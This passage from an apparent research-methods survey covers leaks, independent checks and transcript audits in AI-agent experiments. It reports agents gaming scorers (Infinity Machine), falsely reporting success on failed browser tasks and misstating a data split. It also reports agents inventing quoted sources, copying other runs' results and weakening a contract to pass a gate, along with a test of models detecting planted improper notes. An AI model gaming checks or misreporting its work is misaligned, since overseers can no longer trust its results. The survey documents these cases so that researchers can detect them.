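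*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a leak into one condition. The researchers ran a customer-service benchmark, TAU-bench, with several harnesses, one of which showed the model worked examples. After spending about $1,000 on runs with this harness, they discovered that its example file contained test items, and they discarded all the results from that harness. The file came from the benchmark's official repository, and the paper does not state who compiled it.

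Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, caught a similar leak before the final test. The paper compares simpler systems with an agent that answers business questions from a database. The agent relied on a handwritten list of synonyms. Five phrases on the list matched none of the development or validation questions but all 16 ambiguous questions in the test, so they could only have come from the test set. The test had 80 questions, so the phrases could have added up to 20 points to the agent's score and nothing to the other systems' scores. After Lee deleted them, the agent still led a larger model by 23.7 points. But the author of the list had seen test questions while designing the agent, which may have influenced other choices, so Lee does not claim that the test was clean.

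A leak can also hide the effect a study is looking for. Canedo (2026), in *Self-Reflective APIs*, tested whether agents recover better from a rejected request if the error message includes a machine-readable correction. Agents in the comparison condition should have received only a plain-English diagnosis. In an early version, agents in both conditions did about equally well, because the plain-English messages also named the correction, such as the exact brand of flour a recipe needed. Removing the corrections from these messages did not widen the gap as expected. Canedo then found that the prompts in every condition included the experimenters' notes to themselves on what counted as success. After both repairs, the machine-readable correction raised success rates by 36.7 percentage points with one Claude model and 40.0 with another, with 30 attempts per condition.

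The corrections in the plain-English messages were a leak if the experiment was meant to test whether a correction helps, because the comparison condition must then contain none. A test of whether a machine-readable format helps needs the same correction in both conditions, in different forms. Canedo credits the format, but the repaired experiment changes both the format and the information.

### A prompt that contained the answers

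*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) tested how well agents extract specifications, such as a sensor's supply voltage, from the datasheets of electronic components. Its main benchmark has 25 specifications from three components. An answer passes if it contains the required text and the agent reports enough confidence in it.

Late in development, Ye and Lin reviewed the code and found that the agents already had the answers. The prompt builder, the part of the harness that assembles the agent's instructions, copied the entire record for each specification into the prompt. The record included the correct value, the page and passage where it appeared, the required text and the scoring tolerance. Curators had also written a description of each specification, and most of these repeated the numerical answer. The preprint does not state whether a person or an agent wrote the prompt builder.

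Ye and Lin fixed both leaks on 18 May 2026. They restricted the prompt to an approved list of fields, rewrote the descriptions and added 12 automated tests to stop the leaks from returning. They reran the full benchmark that day, and again on 20 May after correcting a separate fault in how requests reached the models. The published agent results come from later runs, on 21 and 22 May for Qwen3.6-27B and on 5 June for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1.

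They do not report how the scores changed, so the size of the leak's effect is unknown. In the published runs, Claude and GPT-5.1 passed all 25 items in each of three repeats, so the leak can't have raised their scores above what they achieve without it. Qwen passed 23, 19 and 15 items. Of its 18 failures, 17 were runs that timed out or ended without a submitted answer.

Rerunning the models does not undo design decisions, which Ye and Lin dated using the project's version history. They settled the specifications, the required text and the minimum confidence between 5 and 12 May, and the rules for attributing failures on 6 May, all while the prompt was leaking. They wrote their rules for detecting silent failures on 22 May, after the repair. The required text is a particular worry because an agent that can see it will usually include it, so an unreasonable requirement might never have caused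 a failure.

To check that text, a second person derived it again from the datasheets without seeing the original list. The two versions agreed on 21 of the 25 specifications. They differed on two, one because of a unit and the other because the second person had copied the wrong number. The second person left the remaining two blank. The instructions for this check also leaked slightly, because they used one of the answers, "1.7", as a formatting example. An earlier draft had given away four answers. The check didn't cover the choice of specifications.

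### Measurements that arrived too early

The datasheet study had another leak, between its two phases. In the first, the agent was meant to extract a value from the datasheet alone. In the second, it could use tools that took readings from real sensors in a test chamber, and predict whether these would confirm the datasheet. Initially, only an instruction in the prompt kept the phases apart. Agents called a measurement tool before submitting their answer in 80% of Claude's runs, all of GPT-5.1's and 92% of Qwen's.

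On 5 June, Ye and Lin changed the harness to withhold the measurement tools until the agent had submitted its answer. The scores of Claude and GPT-5.1 stayed the same, but a change to Qwen's server prevented a full rerun of that model. Agents that had called the tools before answering had access to the readings, but the calls don't show that they copied them. The readings would have been little help in most cases, because the chamber could confirm only two of the 25 specifications.

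### The same performance in training and test

*The Safeguards Have to Run* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a leak in code that an agent wrote while trying to build a program that could name songs by the band Goose during a live show. This is harder than matching a studio recording because the band changes the speed, key and arrangement (Meiklejohn, *Science at LLM Speed*, 2026). The agent chose the experiments, wrote and ran the code, and interpreted the results without asking for approval at each step. Both posts are first-hand accounts.

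In one experiment, the agent trained a classifier to decide whether two recordings were performances of the same song. Meiklejohn had told it to keep training and test data separate. The agent paired the recordings, divided the pairs at random and reported a clean split. No pair appeared in both sets, but the same recording could appear in one pair in the training set and a different pair in the test set.

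A small example shows how much this can give away. Take three performances of one song (A, B and C) and three of another (D, E and F). They form 15 pairs. Suppose the random split puts three pairs in the test and 12 in training. Each performance belongs to five pairs, so every performance must appear in training. If the test pairs are the ones below, the training pairs reveal all three answers:

| Test pair | Training pairs that reveal the answer | Answer |
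|---|---|---|
| B and C | A and B are the same song; so are A and C | Same |
| E and F | D and E are the same song; so are D and F | Same |
| A and D | A and E are different songs; D and E are the same | Different |

A classifier could score 100% by memorising which recordings belong together, without learning anything that applies to a new performance. A real classifier can memorise features of individual recordings and what each one matched, though it would not explicitly reason through the pairs.

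The researcher can fix this by dividing the performances first and then forming pairs only within each group. With A, B, D and E in training and C and F in the test, there are six training pairs and one test pair, and the researcher discards the eight pairs that cross the boundary. One pair is too few for a test, so the method needs more recordings. With 80 performances in training and 20 in the test, there are 3,160 training pairs and 190 test pairs, and the researcher discards 1,600.

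The right way to group the data depends on the claim. Splitting by performance tests whether the classifier can handle new performances of songs it was trained on. A researcher has to split by song to claim that it works on unfamiliar songs. Related items also carry less information than the same number of independent items. Lee's questions came in families built from shared templates, and when Lee resampled whole families instead of single questions, the interval around the agent's 23.7-point lead widened to include zero.

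Meiklejohn reports, without giving figures, that correcting the split lowered the classifier's performance but left some useful signal. For a second attempt, Meiklejohn wrote stricter rules that reserved 25 recordings of five songs for a final test. But the agent used 22 of them in its analyses while it was still choosing its method, because nothing blocked access. Meiklejohn later found 1,120 files from the abandoned work in shared storage. A newer project had used 131 of them to calculate a threshold, although removing them barely changed the threshold.

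Agents in other studies have also picked up material from other runs. In *ResearchGym* (2026), Claude Code could not generate the data it needed, so it searched the file system, found folders from five earlier runs and copied their results. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), one agent read another's unfinished solution through a shared Git database. Results shared this way can't count as independent confirmation. The second study recommends a fresh copy of the repository for each run, without earlier logs or test data. Blocking access is safer than telling the agent not to look, as with Ye and Lin's measurement tools.

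### Labels that reveal the purpose

A label can change a model's behaviour even if it doesn't contain the answer. Contrast Security's *Contaminated by Design*, a vendor's own account, describes a test of several AI agents on code with a known security flaw. Three reviewing agents rated the flaw as critical, but a coordinating agent overruled them and the flaw stayed in place. The coordinator's working directory was called "vulnfactory", after the company's vulnerability research project, and the coordinator concluded that the flaw was intentional. Staff discovered this by reading its reasoning. After they renamed the directory "work", the agents fixed the flaw in later runs. The company does not say how many runs it made, so the later fixes alone are weak evidence that the name caused the error, but the coordinator's recorded reasoning supports that explanation.

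The evidence about scorers is stronger. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten language models rate sets of story elements on a seven-point scale. They took pairs of sets that a model had rated almost equally without labels, and labelled each set either "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. Sets with the "own" label averaged about 4.9 and sets with the "other" label about 4.5, whichever model had really chosen them. All ten models rated sets higher under the "own" label.

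An agent that scores its own method against a baseline could therefore find a gap of 0.4 points caused by the labels alone. The ratings in this experiment were subjective, and labels would probably have less effect on a judge that compares a number with an answer key. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) points out that when a judge rates a revised version, its context may also contain the score it gave earlier.

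### Checking for leaks

The easiest check is to save the exact text the model receives in each condition and compare the versions for the same item. Only the treatment should differ. In the arithmetic study, this would reveal worked examples that appear only in the checking prompt, but not an answer that appears in every condition, because the comparison shows only differences.

Searching the prompts for the answers covers that case. Canedo's script lists the correct values, adds some likely rewordings and searches every part of the task that the model can see. If it finds a match, it returns an error code, which can stop the experiment before it starts.

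A search for leaked answers has to include every condition. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) asked models to find the source file behind a reported software issue. The path or name of a correct file appeared in 63 of 199 benchmark issues (31.7%) and 57 of 199 comparison issues (28.6%). Since the rates were similar, the leak was unlikely to favour either side by much. Excluding every pair with a leak removed 98 of the 199 pairs. The remaining benchmark issues were much shorter than the excluded ones, so results from the remaining pairs apply to a narrower set of problems.

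Searching for the exact text of an answer misses leaks that paraphrase it, but a broader search raises false alarms. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) automatically searched the files, model calls and event logs from seven tasks and got 348 hits. A person read them and found no real leaks. Some hits came from agents that had used the phrase "ground truth" for their own test cases. *GroundEval* (2026) tries to prevent leaks by hiding the answer from the model that words the questions and rejecting any question that contains the answer.

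Running the test without the source documents can expose a leak however it is worded, because an agent with no datasheet can only get a correct answer from the prompt, from memory or by luck. Ye and Lin tried this after one model passed their benchmark without opening a datasheet. With the document tools removed, Claude got 7 of 25 specifications right, GPT-5.1 got one and Qwen got none. Six of Claude's seven correct answers were about the most widely documented component, which suggests they came from memory rather than a remaining leak. If the prompt had still contained the answers, all three models should have done far better.

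A researcher can hide condition labels from a scorer by replacing them with random codes in file names, headings and metadata, and keeping the key separate until the scores are final. Scoring the same outputs with and without the extra information shows how much it affects the scores, and *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) includes such a comparison. A scorer may still recognise the condition from the output itself. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, a simple classifier correctly identified which of ten models had chosen a set of story elements in 50.7% of cases, compared with 10% by chance, although the sets contained none of the models' own writing.

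## Checking a result by independent routes and by separate measures

Triangulation means working out what else must be true if an effect is real, then testing it with code or data that do not share the part under suspicion. A check for one type of bug, such as a search for leaked answers or a count of cut-off replies, can find only that type. Triangulation can also find faults that nobody has thought of, because it starts from the claim.

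### What else must be true

In the arithmetic study, the faulty parser made checking appear to lower accuracy from 60% to 48%. The agent's explanation was that models told to check their work change correct answers to wrong ones. If so, two other things should be true:

- The outputs from the checking condition should contain correct answers that the model later replaced. A text search can look for the correct number and see whether a different answer follows it, without using the parser.
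- The gap should remain in a new run where the model submits its answer as a number through a tool, so that no code has to find the answer in a sentence.

Here both predictions would fail. The search would turn up few replaced answers, and the gap would disappear in the new run.

A prediction is useful only if the bug would not produce the same result. The agent's explanation also implies a bigger gap on easy problems, where models have more correct answers to lose. But the faulty parser produces the same pattern (18 points on easy problems and 2 on hard ones), so observing that pattern would not help the researcher decide between the explanation and the bug.

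A test of this kind revealed a fault in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, the October 2026 preprint on a game and a conveyor simulator. In the game, a small model learned to shoot enemies by copying a scripted teacher. The game does not pause while a player decides, so slow players miss some time steps. To compare players fairly, the researchers recorded which steps each one missed and replayed games with the same gaps. AI agents wrote the study's experiment scripts, so an agent probably wrote the replay program.

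The program ran normally and skipped almost exactly the right share of steps, but hit accuracy rose to about 99% for every player. In the recorded games, a retrained version of the model had hit 87.8% of its shots and the original 80.9%. The replay cut this 6.9-point lead to 0.4 points, which would have suggested that retraining hardly helped.

The counts of kills and shots revealed the fault, because 124 of the 150 replayed games had more kills than shots, which never happened in the recorded games. The program had held down the fire button between decisions, but its counter registered a shot only when a new decision took effect. The researchers had also required in advance that at least 90% of the replayed games match the recordings exactly in shots, hits and kills. None of the games did, and the researchers did not use the results as evidence.

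### Why the second route has to be independent

The replay program's self-test could not detect the fault. It compared the program with another that followed the same rule for held buttons, so the two agreed.

Suppose two checks each miss 30% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of faults. If both read the output of the same faulty parser, they tend to miss the same faults, and the share that both miss stays close to 30%.

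Most real checks fall somewhere between these extremes. Let s be the share of faults that lie in a part common to all the checks, where every check misses them, and q the chance that a check misses any other fault. Then

share of faults missed by all k checks = s + (1 − s)qᵏ

With s = 0.2 and q = 0.125, a single check still misses 30% of faults, but adding more checks soon stops helping:

| Number of checks | Fully independent | A fifth of faults in a shared part | Same blind spots |
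|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% | 30% |

In the middle column, a researcher who has run two checks would gain almost nothing from three more of the same kind. Replacing the shared part would help far more. For the arithmetic study, the choice of second route might look like this:

| Second route | What it shares with the first | Can it expose the parser fault? |
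|---|---|---|
| Rerun with new random seeds | All the code and the answer key | No |
| A different significance test | Everything up to the scores | No |
| A judge model that sees only the parsed answers | The outputs, parser and answer key | No |
| A new parser for the saved outputs | The outputs and answer key | Yes |
| New trials with answers submitted through a tool | The problems and answer key | Yes |
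| New problems and new code by someone who has not seen the old code | Only the claim | Yes |

A new parser takes little effort to write, but it can't reveal a leak that changed the outputs. The last route can reveal the most faults, but its result is harder to interpret because a different answer could come from the change in problems rather than from a fault.

Even new random seeds may not provide new data. In the game study, 200 seeds produced only 103 different games when the scripted teacher played, and one game came up 98 times. The researchers therefore counted distinct games instead of seeds when calculating their intervals.

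Automated research systems rarely include an external check. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that worked in a closed loop. Seven reran experiments mechanically, and another was described as validating its results but had no external check. The only one with an external check predates language-model agents.

### Testing the analysis code on known answers

Researchers can test an analysis script before using it on the real results by giving it data with a known answer. In the arithmetic study, a positive control could be an invented results file with success rates of 70% and 50%, and the script must report a 20-point difference. For a negative control, the researcher could shuffle the condition labels 1,000 times. About 50 of the shuffled files should give a "significant" difference at the 5% threshold. If 300 do, the script is probably treating related observations as independent.

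Neither control would catch the faulty parser. Shuffling the labels happens after the parser has run, so it only spreads the parser's errors evenly over the two conditions. Running the plain prompt in both conditions misses the fault because the parser fails only on the kind of output that the checking instruction produces. The control has to enter the pipeline before the suspect part, which here means giving the parser correct answers in several formats, including full sentences.

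According to the game study's preprint, the researchers ran every analysis script on positive and negative controls before using it on the results. They also tested their main measure, hit accuracy, on scripted players known to differ. The teacher hit 99.7% of its shots, a version that fired whenever an enemy was within 15 degrees hit 31.9%, and a version with a half-second delay hit nothing. A version that didn't step sideways hit 99.8%, so hit accuracy could not distinguish it from the teacher, although that version reacted slightly faster.

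These checks show that the measure can detect large differences in aim and timing, but they don't guarantee that every counter works. A summary field for held actions read zero in every live run because it counted only simulated delays, so the researchers used the game engine's clock instead.

### When agents disagree and nothing is broken

Two independent analyses can give different answers even when neither has a bug, because researchers make different, equally defensible choices. Economists call the resulting spread in answers nonstandard error, to distinguish it from the standard error.

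*Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) measured this spread among 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6. Each agent worked alone in an isolated container. In a trial run without isolation, the researchers had seen that agents could look at each other's outputs. All the agents had the same six questions and the same data on trading in SPY, a large American stock fund, from 2015 to 2024.

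One question was whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year, while 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6% a year. Both results can be right because share prices rose over the period. Agents that chose the same measure agreed closely. The middle half of their estimates spanned 0.25 percentage points for dollars and 0.11 for shares.

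A researcher can tell such a difference from a bug by asking each agent to calculate the other's measure. If both then find that share volume fell by 4.6%, the agents had used different definitions of "volume". If they get different numbers for the same measure, at least one of them has probably made a mistake or handled the data differently. The researcher can also check the two original results against the price. Dollar volume is share volume times price, so the two growth rates should differ by roughly the growth rate of the price.

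Agreement among agents is equally ambiguous, because they may all use the same wrong method. All 150 agents estimated change by fitting a linear trend over time, a method that only 35% of human teams had chosen in an earlier study with different data and mostly different questions. The wording of the agents' instructions may have encouraged it. If a linear trend had been the wrong method, all 150 agents would still have agreed on it. The agents' choices also varied by model. For market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one family of measures, and every Opus agent used another. Agents built on different models are therefore likely to share fewer habits, though both of these models come from the same company.

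Gao and Xiao then let the agents revise their work twice. After written reviews from two AI reviewers, 44% of the agents changed an estimate by more than half a percentage point a year, but the overall spread barely changed. After the agents read the five highest-rated papers, the spread narrowed on three of the six questions, widened on two and did not change on the sixth. On price impact, the share of agents using the most popular measure rose from 56% to 99%. On trading volume, where the five papers differed, 136 of the 150 agents switched measures, many in opposite directions. Agents that have read the same papers no longer count as independent checks, and Gao and Xiao conclude that the final estimates were more alike but no "more correct".

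The 150 estimates also had one step in common. The agents reported effects in different units, and an Opus agent converted them to percentages per year. A mistake in the conversion could have made agents seem to disagree when they did not.

### One experiment, several scores

A single headline number can hide a conflict between measures. A per-dimension recheck can reveal the conflict by examining each scored quantity, threshold, model and condition separately. One example comes from a February 2026 experiment that Claude Code designed, coded, ran and scored, with about two hours of input from the person who had the original idea. That person's first-hand posts are the only evidence about the experiment.

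The experiment tested whether a warning makes models more likely to report a planted instruction. In some conditions the model received a note, supposedly from an earlier session, that recommended something improper, such as favouring the company's own products. In some conditions the model also read a warning that its inputs might have been modified to test it. Combining the two factors gave a 2×2 design:

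| | No note | Note |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | Baseline | Does the model report the note unprompted? |
| Warning | Does the warning cause false alarms? | Does the warning make reports more common? |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o each did 50 tasks in each of the four conditions, for a total of 400 runs. Evaluators scored each output for detection (0 to 3) and report quality (1 to 5), and recorded whether the model followed the note. A detection score of 2 meant the model had clearly identified the improper advice, and a 3 meant it had also recognised the note as planted.

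| Measure, with the note present | Claude, without and with warning | Change | GPT-4o, without and with warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection score of 2 or more | 90%, 100% | +10 points | 52%, 82% | +30 points |
| Detection score of 3 | 54%, 82% | +28 points | 4%, 14% | +10 points |
| Report quality | 4.20, 4.54 | +0.34 | 2.70, 3.26 | +0.56 |
| Followed the note | 0%, 0% | 0 points | 30%, 6% | −24 points |

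The write-up concludes that the effect was "much larger for Claude", but this is true only at the strict threshold, and GPT-4o changed more on the other three measures. Averaging the two models would have hidden this conflict, because the average gain is 20 points at the looser threshold and 19 at the strict one.

This is partly because Claude began at 90% on the looser threshold and could gain at most 10 points. Comparing odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) gives a different answer again, since at the strict threshold the warning multiplied the odds of detection by about 3.9 for both models.

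The samples are also small. At the strict threshold, GPT-4o's detections rose from 2 to 7 out of 50 runs. If we treat the runs as independent, the rough 95% interval for how much more Claude gained than GPT-4o at that threshold is −3 to 39 percentage points. At the looser threshold, the interval for how much more GPT-4o gained than Claude is 1 to 39 points. The data support the claim that the warning increased detection, but they don't establish which model benefited more.

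The same eight Claude sub-agents scored all four measures, so the measures are separate but not independent routes. Each sub-agent read the experiment's design before scoring a batch of 50 outputs, so it knew the hypothesis, and it could also see the condition labels. The sub-agents reported no planted notes in the conditions without a note. This is a useful negative control, but it doesn't show that they scored the other conditions fairly. A script that counts how often the model's advice recommended the company's products would be a more independent test. If the warning works, that count should fall for GPT-4o.

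Only one of the eight evaluators flagged a data problem that affected 68% of the runs. If that means 272 of the 400, the affected runs came from at least six batches, so at least five evaluators scored affected outputs without raising the problem. The posts do not describe the problem or say whether it was corrected before the table was published, so the flag is not evidence that the result is wrong. They also mention a parsing bug that one sub-agent caught and the person later confirmed, which may be the same problem.

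This case is also a reason not to combine evaluators' findings by majority vote, which would have discarded the only warning. If each evaluator had an independent one-in-eight chance of noticing such a problem, all eight would miss it about a third of the time.

### Comparing the paper with the run files

Researchers can also check whether the numbers in a paper match the files that the experiment produced. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 117 computer science papers by three agents, which had chosen the ideas, run the experiments and written the papers themselves. Two of the researchers checked each paper against its results file, logs and code. They recorded a mismatch if the reported numbers differed from the files, or if the paper described components or settings that were not in the code.

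| Agent and model | Papers with a mismatch | Average score from the paper alone | Average score with access to the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 5% | 4.93 | 4.51 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 31% | 5.45 | 4.60 |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 77% | 4.24 | 3.38 |

AI reviewers scored the papers on a ten-point scale. Claude Code led Codex by about half a point when the reviewer saw only the paper, but the lead almost vanished when reviewers could also read the files. Access to the files may not explain the whole change, because the first score came from a separate reviewing system and the second came from the same three agents that had written the papers, working from different instructions.

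Scores on separate dimensions were more informative than the average. Codex scored highest on reproducibility and on whether the results matched the files, and Claude Code on novelty and significance. All three agents scored lowest on experimental rigour.

The people checking the papers had already seen the AI reviews, which may have influenced what they noticed. The two people assigned to each paper also worked together, so their joint verdict doesn't measure how often two independent readers would have agreed.

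Zhang and colleagues classify these mismatches as fabrication, but some could have innocent causes, such as a results file from an earlier run. A match doesn't prove that a result is correct. If the faulty parser had written 48% to the results file and the agent had copied it accurately, the paper would pass this check. Outsiders often can't make the comparison, because most of the systems in Ding and colleagues' survey don't release their seeds or execution traces.

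The game study automated the comparison. Scripts generated every reported number from the log files, and a separate check compared the manuscript with those files. Simple counts of words, pages and citations also showed that an agent asked to typeset the paper had cut the text from 7,545 words to about 1,100, though it had reported that it had finished.

### A gate between the run and the report

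A harness can require such checks. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025), a single-author preprint, describes a system with two gates. Before a run, the approval gate checks a contract that lists the run's identifier, the files it must produce and the metrics it must record. The gate rejects placeholders such as "TBD", and three agents must approve the contract.

After the run, the verification gate queries MLflow, a program that keeps records of experiments. It checks that:

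1. The run exists under its identifier.
2. The run's status is "finished".
3. All the required files are present.
4. Any metrics named in the contract fall within the specified ranges.

The fourth check applies only if the contract specifies such ranges. A result reaches the report only if it passes.

Chen tested three versions of the system once on each of eight tasks, all with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With prompts alone, the agents claimed success on all eight tasks but had the required evidence for none of them. Chen reports a "hallucination" rate of 25%, or two tasks, with only the verification gate. With an approval gate as well, seven tasks passed, the approval gate blocked the eighth, and the reported rate was 0%. The full system took 26 minutes, compared with 24 for prompts alone.

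These rates are weaker evidence than they appear. Chen counts a false claim when a task marked as verified fails a later check of its evidence, but that check repeats the gate's own MLflow queries. A system that marks tasks as verified only after they pass those queries will almost inevitably score zero. The version without gates did not have to log to MLflow, so some of its failures may reflect missing records rather than false results. The preprint is also inconsistent about the middle version. One table lists five verified tasks and another lists six, and according to the detailed accounts, the verification gate correctly blocked both of the supposed hallucinations. The approval gate therefore prevented wasted runs on these tasks, but the test doesn't show that it prevented false claims.

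One of the seven passes also depended on a change to the contract. An agent had promised eight metrics for a training task, but its code recorded only five. The approval gate rejected the contract, the agent removed the three missing metrics from it, and the task passed. This may be reasonable if the three metrics were unimportant, but if one of them was the main outcome, the final report would omit the answer to the research question even though every number in it was verified.

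The gate would also pass the arithmetic study with its faulty parser. The run exists and has finished, all its files are present, and 48% is within any plausible range for a success rate. To catch the fault, the contract would have to include a test that the parser would fail, such as correctly scoring a set of sentence-style answers known to be right.

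## Reading transcripts, from hand samples to automated audits

A run can finish, save all its files and pass a gate like Chen's without ever attempting its task. Someone has to read the transcript to find out what happened during the run. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) read transcripts from one of its evaluations and found that one model had refused to work in about 30% of its attempts. These refusals did not show up in the model's pass rate.

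### 6,390 transcripts in three steps

The evaluation had 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must break into a computer system and submit a hidden string of text called the flag. Nine models from two unnamed developers made ten attempts at each task, which produced 6,390 transcripts. The main score was the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts, and the newest model from each developer reached 55%.

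Staff began by reading failed attempts at ten of the tasks. A model labelled B4 kept refusing, often by typing its refusal into the tool meant for submitting flags. Three others gave up gradually, declaring a task impossible or asking the user for help before they stopped calling tools.

The next step was to look at overall features of the transcripts, such as their length and mix of messages. About 30% of B4's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, about 85 times per attempt. The harness treated each refusal as a wrong flag and let the model try again.

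The share of messages that contained a tool call would not have revealed this. It was below 75% for three other models but close to 100% for B4, because B4's refusals were tool calls.

Finally, staff searched for particular phrases. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" appeared in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of those from B5, the same developer's newest model. A usage-policy warning appeared in 31% of B5's transcripts. To find statements whose wording was harder to predict, such as "the task can't be solved with the information provided", they had GPT-4.1 check each message, which worked better than giving it whole transcripts. Checking 90 failed attempts for one statement cost about £30, so checking all 6,390 transcripts at the same rate would have cost about £2,100.

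The harness worked as written here, counting refusals as failures. That is valid for measuring whether a model will carry out an attack when asked. But if the question is whether the model can carry one out, it is a condition-correlated error, because it lowers B4's score far more than most of the others.

The size of that error depends on how the refusals were spread across tasks. If B4 had refused three in ten attempts at every task, it would still have had seven real tries at each, and its score would have changed little. If it had refused every attempt at 30% of the tasks, it could not have scored above 70%. There are signs that the refusals clustered on certain tasks. B4 hardly used its main tools in seven of ten sampled failed attempts, each at a different task. UK AISI could not tell how many more tasks B4 would have solved if it had tried.

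### How many transcripts to read

UK AISI acknowledged that its hand reading needed a sampling procedure that would limit how common an unseen fault could be. The basic rule is simple. If a fault affects a share p of runs, and a researcher picks n transcripts at random, then

chance of meeting the fault at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault occurs in 5% of runs, reading 59 transcripts gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because the chance that none of them contains the fault is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

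| Share of runs with the fault | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The rule also works in reverse. If a fault appears in none of 59 randomly chosen transcripts, the researcher can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 5% of runs, but it may still affect some. The last two rows show why spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) warned in late 2025.

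A reader who recognises a fault only half the times they come across it needs to read 119 transcripts instead of 59. Faults also cluster. If a fault affects every attempt at a few tasks, reading ten transcripts from the same task reveals little more than reading one, so the sample should cover as many tasks as possible.

A researcher comparing conditions should sample each one separately. B4's refusals made up only about 3% of all 6,390 transcripts, so a random sample of 59 from the whole set would have had an 86% chance of including at least one, while a random sample of nine from B4 alone would have had a 96% chance. Once a reader spots a fault, a text search can count it in every transcript and show whether it affects one condition more than another.

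### What agents say about their own runs

An agent's summary is much quicker to read than its transcript, but it may leave out the fault. One developer had two models operate a web browser in 160 runs across four tasks. After each run, the harness compared the page with a success condition that the agent had never seen. The agent failed but reported success in 91 runs, and neither model reported a failure in any run. The developer wrote the harness and ran the test alone, and nobody has repeated it.

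In an earlier run with another model, Llama-3.3-70B, the agent's summary did not match the transcript. The agent logged in to a website and correctly noted that a "Logout" link meant it had succeeded. It then clicked the link, which logged it out, and cited the reappearance of the "Login" link as proof of success. A reader can see the mistake at the fourth step of the transcript, but in the summary the agent only claims success and gives a plausible reason.

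The agents did better when the fault was obvious. When the developer ended the login session halfway through the task, the model Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs.

Sometimes an agent's notes reveal a problem that its score hides. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a system whose agents look for better solutions to open problems and keep a notebook as they work. In four incidents, agents exploited a weakness in a scorer, and in two of them the agents' own reports described the exploit before Ganesan found it in the scores:

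- One task was to build the smallest neural network that could add ten-digit numbers. An agent moved four of the network's weights into the program as constants, so the scorer counted one parameter instead of five. The agents disclosed this when asked what a reviewer might object to.
- Another task was to find signs of planets in telescope data. An agent wrote in its notebook that there was extra credit for kinds of signal with no upper limit, and then submitted 279 of them.

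These are cases of gaming, but each also exposed a fault in a scorer that Ganesan had written with an AI assistant. He concludes that reading the notebooks is an easy way to detect such problems. It is easy, but two out of four is weak evidence for how often it works. Ganesan did not audit the transcripts systematically, so he may have missed exploits that no agent mentioned.

### A right answer without a single tool call

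Agents can also invent evidence for a correct answer. While developing the datasheet benchmark described earlier, Ye and Lin found that Qwen3.5-27B had passed every specification without calling any tool, so it had never opened a datasheet. Its values were correct, but it had made up the passages it quoted as their source. The benchmark passed these answers because it checked only the values, not how the model had obtained them.

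The cause was a setting in the harness that required each answer to follow a fixed format. With Anthropic's models, the format applied only to the final answer. The server that ran Qwen enforced it from the first token, which blocked the token that begins a tool call, so the model could only write an answer in the required format. No error appeared, and a person found the problem by reading a trace of the tool calls. The preprint does not state whether a person or an agent had written this part of the harness. Ye and Lin fixed the problem by having every model submit its answer through a tool.

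They do not explain how the model knew the correct values, but the prompt leak described earlier may have supplied them.

To catch similar cases automatically, they wrote two rules that look only at which tools an agent called in a run that passed:

- The first rule flags the run if the agent never used a tool for opening or moving around the datasheet.
- The second rule flags it if the agent did open the datasheet but never used the text search or the table reader, the tools it would need for a second look.

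The rules flagged none of 207 ordinary runs with correct answers. If these runs were independent, the true false-alarm rate would be below about 1.4% with 95% confidence. But they came from only 25 specifications, and runs on the same specification tend to have similar results. Counting specifications instead of runs raises the limit to about 11%.

The rules also flagged all 50 runs with planted faults, but the way the faults were planted made this almost certain. In 25 runs, Ye and Lin removed the tools for moving around the datasheet, and in the other 25 they removed the search and the table reader. They then inserted a correct answer. An agent can't call a tool it doesn't have, so each run had a gap that one of the rules checks for. The result confirms that the rules work as written, but it doesn't show how many real faults they would find.

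The rules can't detect when a tool returns blank or wrong text, because the agent still makes all the expected calls. In a further test of 100 runs with Claude and GPT-5.1, the tools worked but returned either blank text or text from a different component's datasheet. The agents answered in only eight runs, and all eight answers were wrong. Six came from the other datasheet.

### Giving the logs to an AI auditor

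An AI auditor can look for faults that are hard to express as a rule about tool calls. After testing Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, Luo and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to audit projects from both systems. They assembled 200 projects for each of four faults, half with the fault and half without. The model had to detect whether the fault was present, first from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code.

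With the paper alone, it was right 51% of the time, close to chance. It flagged 47% of the faulty projects and 44% of the sound ones. With the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faults caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
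| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
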